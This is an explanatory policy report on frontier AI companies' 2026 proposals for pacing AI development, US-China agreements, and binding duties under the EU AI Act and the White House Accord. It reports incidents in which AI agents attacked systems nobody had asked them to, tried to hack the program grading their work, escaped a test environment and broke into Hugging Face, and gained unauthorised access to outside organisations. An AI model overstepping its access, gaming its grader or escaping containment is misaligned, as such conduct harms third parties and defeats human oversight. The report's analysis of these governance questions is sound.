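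Finally, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 will be as dangerous in ten years as it is now, but 10²⁶ operations will probably produce a more capable model as algorithms improve. An AI treaty might therefore need to revise its threshold every year, and states and companies could lobby over each revision. The treaty would also have to specify how to count operations, because chips can perform more of them per second when they use less precise numbers.

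### Entrenching the leaders

Critics have accused the developers of seeking rules that would protect their own position. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were attempting regulatory capture. The same month Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, argued that large companies were exaggerating the danger of extinction to get rules that would burden open-source competitors. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta was competing by giving its models away. In Paris, Vance later voiced a similar suspicion of incumbents.

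A global agency could entrench the leading AI companies. They would help write the tests because they know the technology best. They could afford large compliance departments, while a challenger reaching the threshold for the first time would face the whole cost at once. They would also gain from uniform rules. The scientist Gary Marcus, who supported an international agency, told the senators that companies did not want to train a separate model for each of 190 countries.

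Hassabis rejected LeCun's charge and said that discussion of regulating superintelligence had to begin early. Under OpenAI's proposal, the threshold would apply to OpenAI first and exempt small companies and open-source projects, so the proposal is unlikely to be an attempt to crush start-ups.

That defence depends on whether the threshold changes over time. If it stays at a fixed capability, cheaper computing and better algorithms will bring more small developers above it, and they will face the burdens that OpenAI wanted to spare them. If regulators keep raising it to cover only the leaders, small developers will avoid those burdens but will also be free to build models that were widely considered dangerous a few years earlier. The annual cap on capability growth is less open to the charge of entrenchment because it would hold back the companies at the frontier and give others time to catch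 up.

The agency's funding and membership also matter. TechRadar asked whether the standards body that Hassabis proposed in 2026 could be independent enough to challenge the companies paying for it and legitimate enough to matter outside the United States. Beijing has responded to American-led plans by calling for a global organisation open to all countries, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action*. In 2023, Altman suggested enforcing standards through American control of chips, which Chinese officials could reasonably regard as a way to entrench the United States' position.

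### Postponing national rules

Critics also suspect that companies call for a global agency because creating one would take so long. Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953, and the NPT's inspection duty took effect only in 1970. A company could support a treaty that far off, giving up almost nothing, while opposing laws that would apply next year.

OpenAI has objected to concrete rules at the EU, state and federal levels while supporting other forms of regulation. Two days after the 2023 post appeared, Altman said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, then under negotiation. He withdrew the threat within days. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill on the safety of frontier models, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. The following year, Altman told the Senate that requiring prior federal approval would be disastrous.

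OpenAI has a reasonable defence. The European draft would have covered many systems below the frontier, which OpenAI had always wanted to exempt, and separate state laws can conflict. In 2023 Altman also told Congress to act without waiting for the rest of the world, and the post put national rules before the international agency. But this does not explain why he turned against prior approval in 2025. He may have sincerely changed his mind, since Chinese competitors had become much stronger and GPT-4 had not caused a catastrophe. His new position also suited OpenAI, which wanted to release models quickly.

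In Davos in January 2026, the journalist Emily Chang asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other major AI company was willing to join. He answered, "I think so", and recalled his hope that scientists would collaborate as AGI approached. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright. His answer commits him to nothing until every rival agrees. The standards body he proposed six months later is less open to this criticism, because the United States could set it up without waiting for China.

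## What international limits did the firms propose in 2026?

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubted that anyone could persuade authoritarian states to stop building powerful AI. By September he had described four kinds of agreement that the United States might seek with them, the most ambitious being a pause. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind publicly supported his call to slow down, though mostly just its general direction. The companies' detailed proposals for binding duties that year were usually for American law, and they only outlined their international proposals.

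### Amodei's doubts in January

Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He thought the recipe was so simple that powerful AI emerged almost by itself from the right mix of data and computing power. He also thought authoritarian countries would keep going if democracies slowed down. He saw no way to convince them to stop, because AI was worth too much to them economically and militarily and no existing mechanism could enforce a promise to stop.

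He did see a way to slow down a little without China's consent. Democracies could extend their lead by denying China advanced chips and the machines that make them, then use some of that lead to build AI more carefully.

In February he reportedly said he would back a mutual slowdown if each side could verify that the other was complying. This is a smaller change than it seems, because his January objection was largely about enforcement, and verification would provide part of what he had said was missing.

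### The plans of June and July

In June Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, asked for binding American regulation. Anthropic had until then supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, such as those in California and New York. Now he wanted the government to treat frontier models as it treats aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must approve before they carry passengers. His proposal would make several things compulsory for developers of models above a threshold of computing power:

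- testing by a qualified third party for four dangers, namely cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three;
- strong security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- prompt reports of safety incidents in the same four areas.

The government could block a model that failed its tests. The testers could be officials, or private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. These duties mostly concern releasing a model, so a company could still train one it was not allowed to release.

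Amodei wanted democracies to form a coalition. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny them to adversaries, and make their testing rules compatible. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the coalition could not impose rules on its members. He hoped that benefits such as trade and shared defence would draw in other countries and eventually the whole world.

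Like the NPT, the coalition would trade access to a technology for acceptance of common standards, but it would also put the leading developers under those standards from the start, which the NPT did not do. It offers very little to China under its current system of government. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against government surveillance, and the Communist Party is unlikely to accept either to get better chips.

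Demis Hassabis's plan, published in July, centred on the industry-funded American standards body described in the previous section. He modelled it on an organisation that American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, and which can fine or expel them. If the AI body copied this arrangement fully, frontier companies would have to join and obey it. Other countries could adopt its standards but would have no formal part in setting them.

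OpenAI's plan was *Built to benefit everyone*, by Sam Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists it among the companies' main statements. Altman's position on compulsory rules was clearer that September, when he welcomed a "federal framework" of safety standards for advanced AI. This was quite different from his 2025 warning to the Senate that prior approval would be disastrous, although a framework of standards need not include prior approval.

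Amodei and Hassabis both proposed starting with American rules and expected other countries to align with them later, as Altman had in 2023. An American company can lobby Congress much more easily than it can start a treaty negotiation. But Beijing would find it hard to distinguish an international standard that began as American law from the rule by a few developed countries that it has complained about at the UN.

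### What 1,171 employees asked for

In July, employees of the frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with 1,171 signatures. The signers included Amodei, Pachocki, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The statement later passed 1,350 signatures, according to 80,000 Hours.

The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discouraged companies and countries from slowing down alone, and the world had no means of slowing everyone together. They therefore asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that countries would need if they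 chose to slow automated AI development.

The signatories ask only for tools that would make a slowdown possible. They don't ask Washington to slow anyone down, negotiate a limit or regulate their employers. Work on such tools can still matter a great deal. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests, and the talks that led to the 1963 test ban began that autumn.

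The statement does not commit the companies either. Its signatories are employees, and those who added comments did so in a personal capacity. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, commented that laboratories should start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

The signatories may also have had a fairly fast pace in mind. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes one of them, Dean Ball, as saying that he and most of the signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". On that reading, AI progress could speed up considerably and still count as paced if it were slower than it would otherwise have been.

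### The essay of 12 September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm it. He did not mean that companies should halt training.

He said two things had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. This is the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves with little human work. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage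 was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He called current models an "almost endless gold mine" of such insight. He believed even an extra year or two spent on safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

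His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company would give a team of outsiders, from an organisation such as the American evaluator METR, the kind of access that employees have. The team would check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
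- *Democratic coordination.* Frontier companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stood in the way.
- *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

The evaluators would get offices, access badges and company laptops, according to the Associated Press report *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise about pacing, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors some governments place inside banks.

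Chinese officials would have little reason to trust METR, an American organisation, to confirm that Anthropic was keeping to a limit. They would probably want Chinese or neutral evaluators inside Anthropic, and American officials would want American or neutral ones at Alibaba and DeepSeek. Anthropic has not offered to admit evaluators from a rival power, and the US government might well forbid it.

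Amodei also wrote that the American lead over China limited how far democracies could slow down by themselves (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). If American companies slowed by more than their lead, he argued, Chinese projects would overtake them.

American companies can delay their own progress by no more than the length of their lead before China catches up. Suppose they are nine months ahead and both countries advance at the same speed. If the Americans drop to half speed, China catches up after 18 months. The Americans will have made nine months' worth of progress by then, so they gain nine months for safety work. If they drop only to three-quarters speed, China catches up after 36 months and the Americans will have made 27 months' worth of progress. They again gain nine months, spread over a longer period.

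Amodei asked for a year or two. If its lead over China is shorter than that, the United States can get that much time only by slowing China as well, through export controls or by agreement.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that the "lead" in this argument is too vague to serve as a limit. One country can have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and drones, and a new release can change the ranking within a month. He accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues. But he warns that if the American lead grows large, China may think it is running out of time and act while it still can, for example against Taiwan. If he is right, lengthening the lead to gain time for safety also creates a danger.

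### Four possible agreements with China

Amodei ranked possible agreements between democracies and authoritarian governments by difficulty. He thought the most feasible was a ban on "certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI", such as making biological weapons. Shared testing of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. The hardest would be "full pacing", or even a pause, in which governments agreed to substantially limit the overall rate of AI development.

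Huamani and Chan describe all four, but they mention a possible checker only for shared testing and no penalty for any of them. Most entries in the last two columns of this table are therefore inferred from existing arrangements or from ones Amodei proposed for domestic companies.

| Agreement | Who would owe the duty? | What would they owe? | Who could check? | What could follow a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
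| Ban on narrow dangerous uses | States, and developers through national law | Not to make biological weapons with AI, or let users do so | National authorities | Prosecution at home, or a complaint to the UN Security Council about a state |
| Shared testing | Developers about to release a model | Tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons | Possibly a global standards body | A national order blocking the release |
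| Speed limit on self-improvement | Developers whose models do AI research | To slow the use of models in building better ones | Evaluators inside the companies | Fines at home, or the other side speeding up again |
| Full pacing or a pause | All frontier developers, including state laboratories | To stay within a limit on overall progress | Inspectors with access to large data centres | The other side resuming development |

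The ban would require the least change from the two governments, because the Biological Weapons Convention already binds both and obliges them to stop anyone on their territory from making such weapons. The ban would add a duty not to let users of AI models make them. A company can refuse dangerous requests and watch for people who keep trying if it runs its model on its own servers, but not if it publishes the model for anyone to download. Even this agreement, the easiest of the four, could therefore be hard to comply with for Chinese developers that publish their models, unless they could comply by keeping the dangerous knowledge out of the model.

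Shared testing would fit Chinese practice fairly well, since companies there already assess public chatbots before launch, though mostly for political content. The tests and their results would be difficult to share, because a good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen contains questions that governments would not want to circulate, and each side would learn from the results what the other's models can do.

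A rule about release would also miss models in internal use. An OpenAI model got into the Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise, when no release test would have applied.

The proposed speed limit directly addresses internal use. Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage and might greatly improve safety. He compared it to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country able to deter the other.

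The comparison with missile treaties has two weaknesses. First, each side could count the other's missile silos from space, but the speed of research inside a laboratory can't be seen from outside and is hard to measure even from inside. Second, the treaties gave the two sides roughly equal forces, whereas if the United States and China both improved their models at the same capped speed, the country behind would stay behind for as long as the agreement lasted. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will refuse any pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one. Another option would be a ceiling that let China catch up first.

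A pause would need the most intrusive checks, because a single hidden project could defeat it. It also has the weakest remedy for cheating. If one side cheats and its models begin to improve themselves quickly, the other may never catch up by resuming its own work. With a ban on biological weapons, the other side can respond to cheating before the weapons spread.

### What the other companies endorsed

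According to Berkowitz's timeline, Amodei published the essay at 10 a.m. Washington time that Saturday. An hour later Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI division, wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis, who by then chaired Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay pointed towards the right path and added that "the details need working through".

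Altman's endorsement was the most specific. According to Huamani and Chan, he called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would admit them too. He said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety. He wrote that AI development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", but that pacing did not mean stopping. He accepted that safety measures had significant downsides but thought the measures were worthwhile.

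Musk's three words contain no promise about evaluators or anything else. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, notes that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, although Musk did sign a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Berkowitz also points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was a major customer for Musk's data centres.

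The three agreed with Amodei that development should be slower, and Altman also agreed to the evaluators. Hassabis had a reservation about the details, which include nearly everything needed to turn the essay's proposals into duties. That day, none of the three publicly chose among the four agreements with China or offered to let an international body inspect his company.

Microsoft's and Meta's positions are less clear. In the newsletter *'All Together Now' in AI*, Parekh (2026) counts Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who said yes, and reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had dissented two days before the essay appeared. Meta is not among the four companies that Berkowitz says endorsed a slower pace. Zhao and two other senior Meta employees, Dawn Song and Summer Yue, had signed the July statement, but their signatures reflect their own views and do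 not commit the company.

### Washington and Beijing

Trump resisted the call, arguing, as he usually does, that regulation could make the United States lose its lead over China. Leavy (2026) sided with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* and praised the "storm" of posts in which Trump wrote about winning.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, responded by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. The challenge is partly fair, since a company can always slow its own work. But Sacks did not address the problem the July signatories had described, that a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals and may hardly change the pace of the field.

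The administration accepted part of the plan on 29 September, when the White House announced its Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. He also applauded the channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi had agreed to set up. Neither the accord nor the channel limits the pace of AI development.

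Despite their dispute over regulation, Amodei and the administration share some views on China. In the September essay, he endorsed Scott Bessent's view that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. On the same day, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, asked the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China and to require testing of frontier models at home.

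Replying for Beijing, Guo Jiakun dismissed the alarm as fearmongering, then asked for stronger safeguards a day later. Berkowitz's claim that "no one in China" was having the same moment of alarm is too strong, because TC260 warned about self-improving AI that same month. However, no leading Chinese developer is known to have joined the call.

Chinese officials also had a reason to dislike Amodei's version. When he restated his third step in November, he described it as coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He was asking China to accept limits on its AI and remain under chip restrictions that China's own safety framework lists as a risk. Amodei sees the two as linked because the restrictions preserve the lead that lets American companies slow down at all. But the restrictions also give China less reason to trust an agreement. A government that wanted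 the agreement enough could offer to relax some controls in exchange for limits it could verify, but Amodei has not suggested this.

### Rules written by a few companies

The sharpest criticism from within the industry came from Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere. Huamani and Chan quote his objection that "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" would set the standards and decide how fast the technology should advance. He particularly disliked the suggestion that the US government give those labs antitrust waivers. He argued that if AI was as consequential as the companies said, a few commercially aligned firms should not write its rules.

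Amodei had called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging". Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic jointly decided to improve their models more slowly, customers would get weaker products than they would have under competition, and a court might treat the companies as a cartel regardless of their motives.

Congress could avoid the problem by setting the limit itself in law, so the companies would need no waiver. A waiver can also come with conditions. Under the Defense Production Act, companies can make voluntary agreements that officials sponsor and supervise, and they gain some protection from antitrust suits. The government used the act in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Such supervision would meet part of Gomez's objection, but Canada would still have no vote. Cohere also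 has its own interest, since it competes with the companies that would be taking part.

Others suspected a commercial motive. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was arguing for an end to open source and for concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was already ahead of its competitors when its chief executive proposed a slowdown, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. If every firm slows down together, the leader keeps its lead. This motive is a good reason to have someone other than Anthropic write the terms, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse.

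Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. METR can report that Anthropic has broken a promise, but it cannot fine the company or close it. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution similarly said that auditing would remain voluntary and under the companies' control until they settled and published their measures.

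Some experts doubted that a slowdown would happen. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Associated Press that it was possible in theory, but that the necessary coordination between companies and governments was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. She suggested that governments instead hold companies responsible for the risks they create and limit their access to the electricity and water that data centres need. Each country could do that without a treaty. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin also thinks that competition within the industry could make a slowdown unlikely.

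### A speed limit with numbers

On 30 November Amodei made the speed limit more specific in his second essay, which proposed five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait after training a model that advanced the frontier before using it to improve later models. He proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for the law, and Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself as an experiment, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), which cites Reuters.

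A waiting period is easier to write into a treaty than a limit on "speed". An inspector would need to know when training ended and whether the company's researchers had used the new model since. Both should appear in the company's records, but the inspector would still have to be sure the records were complete.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous stage. With one wait per generation, waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei had asked for in September. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because a company could keep using its previous model for research during each wait.

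Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had already compared the September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when he wants the car to stop. After reading the November essay, he thought 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

In the same essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In September he had listed a pause as the hardest agreement to reach with China.

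In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, disagrees with Amodei about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he rarely mentions agreements with other countries. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress. He considers an agreement with China probably necessary because the American lead is nowhere near that long. He would pause American AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing.

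## What are the firms bound by today?

Frontier companies already have some binding duties on AI safety, but none comes from an international agreement. The broadest are in the European Union's AI Act, which also applies to foreign companies that offer their models in Europe. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. The pledges companies have signed since 2024 have no legal force, and companies have kept them unevenly.

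| Instrument | Who is covered? | What must they do? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies, by pledge | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds | No official body | Public criticism |
| Chinese industry commitments, 2024 | 17 companies, by pledge | Test models, protect data, disclose some practices | An industry alliance | No stated penalty |
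| EU AI Act | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU, by law | Document models; assess and reduce risks from the most capable | The European Commission | Fines, or removal from the market |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Six companies, by pledge | Set up controls, monitoring, audits and board reviews | Auditors the companies hire | No stated penalty |
| US export controls | Companies under American jurisdiction, by law | Get a licence when the government requires one | The Commerce Department | Fines or prosecution |

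### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

Each company promised that before the Paris summit of February 2025 it would publish a framework for managing severe risks. The framework had to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Neither the United States nor China has accepted a limit of this kind. But each company chooses its own thresholds and decides for itself whether a model has crossed them.

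Most of the leading American developers published a framework by the deadline. xAI had only a draft ready, and said it would revise it within three months but took six. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks it found against 65 criteria based on how other dangerous industries manage risk. None of the twelve was from Zhipu or the French developer Mistral. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. The Seoul text doesn't include most of the practices in the criteria, so a company could keep its promise to publish and still have a weak framework.

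It is harder to establish whether companies follow their frameworks. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published safety information about it only weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about its testing. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. The Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing test results and appoints nobody to settle such disputes.

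Companies have also changed their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. It argued that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors carried on. Many employees of frontier companies repeated this serious argument in July when they asked for a way to slow everyone down together. But the Seoul commitments have no exception for competition. If a company's promise to stop holds only while its rivals also stop, the company needs assurance that they will, which a pledge cannot provide.

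### What Chinese developers promised

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed AI safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China, a body with close ties to the industry ministry. They promised to maintain safety teams, test their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and support research on frontier safety.

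Much of this overlaps with the Seoul commitments, but the Chinese companies did not promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk or to stop developing a model that crossed one. A July 2025 update gave more attention to frontier risks and international cooperation. It was still a pledge to a Chinese industry body, and it gave foreign governments no right to check whether the companies were complying.

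In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published the most detailed Chinese framework of that period. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning, and it covers dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. The framework could give Chinese and American negotiators some shared terms, but it does not oblige commercial companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek to adopt its lines.

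A Chinese company may find its pledge harder to ignore than an American company would, because Chinese regulators already decide which chatbots it may offer to the public. Officials could use that power to punish a company that embarrassed them. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether this had happened, because the government doesn't need to explain such pressure publicly.

### How European law reaches foreign firms

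The AI Act relies on the EU's power to set conditions for entering its own market, since the EU cannot ordinarily regulate what a company does in San Francisco or Hangzhou. Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must follow the Act, regardless of where it has its headquarters, and one based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. The Act also covers foreign companies whose AI systems produce output that organisations in the EU use, as 第一财经 explained to its Chinese readers in August.

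The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Every developer must prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some relief for open-source models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations also counts as posing "systemic risk" unless the developer can show otherwise. Its developer must then:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
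- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack.

The threshold triggers these duties but does not forbid larger models. A company can train a model with a hundred times the threshold's computing power and sell it in Europe if it manages the risks.

A company can also stay out of the EU market. Meta's licences for some Llama models that process images as well as text have excluded companies and individuals based in the EU, a restriction Meta attributed to uncertainty about European regulation. Much of the EU's influence comes from companies not wanting to lose a market of about 450 million people, but a company willing to give up that market could train and use a dangerous model elsewhere. A treaty ratified by both the United States and China would leave fewer places where it could do so.

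### Who signed the Code of Practice?

In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted to explain how developers could meet their duties under the EU AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with the Act either way. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office expects developers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters another way.

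The safety chapter turns something like the Seoul promise into a standard that a regulator can use. A developer of the most capable models must define which risks it would accept and go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. It must usually bring in independent evaluators. It must also file an initial incident report within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days if there is a serious cybersecurity breach. The United States and China have not agreed on reporting deadlines for their own AI incident channel.

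OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first companies to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. No Chinese developer was on the European Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025. Chinese companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU still have to follow the EU AI Act.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The complaint about uncertainty is partly fair, because terms such as "acceptable risk" leave a lot to judgement. But Meta must still meet the Act's requirements, and without the Code it has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

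xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation, and called the copyright provisions an overreach. This is a useful distinction for a frontier treaty, because it suggests that a company may accept common rules on catastrophic risk while rejecting rules on other subjects. xAI still has to comply with the Act on transparency and copyright.

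### Enforcement in late 2026

The European Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, order changes and restrict the model's availability in Europe (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with 50 billion euros in sales, the maximum would be 1.5 billion.

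The Commission sent its first requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, and how much access they gave outside evaluators. It also asked more than thirty companies about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one backed by a fine.

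The first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules concerns two incidents from the summer. OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, which it judged insufficient. The Commission then sent formal requests. In November it asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

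By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The companies may have a good legal defence. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told Euronews that the Act therefore does not cover the incidents. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for trials a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and neither company meant its agents to break into anyone's systems. People familiar with the Commission's thinking say the escapes could still be treated as a failure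 to assess risks during internal research. If that argument fails, the Act, like the Council of Europe's treaty, would not cover a dangerous model until its developer offers it to someone.

Staffing is another weakness. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Cases may also take years. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a total of ten years.

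In a letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), civil society groups and researchers asked EU leaders to enforce the rules fully, including by removing models from the market if necessary. They complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

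European lawmakers can also relax the Act without any other country's consent, and they have already postponed its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, until December 2027. The Commission doesn't think European law is enough. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, is seeking a global agreement through the G7, G20 and UN because incidents like the one at Hugging Face often cross borders.

### The White House Accord

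On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop their own models, did not. Although described as "morally binding", the Accord does not legally bind its signatories. The law firm Arnold & Porter calls it a set of voluntary commitments in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* reports that it leaves room for federal legislation later.

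The companies promised internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by their boards, but the Accord gave no dates. Officials and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

- by 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls;
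- by 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

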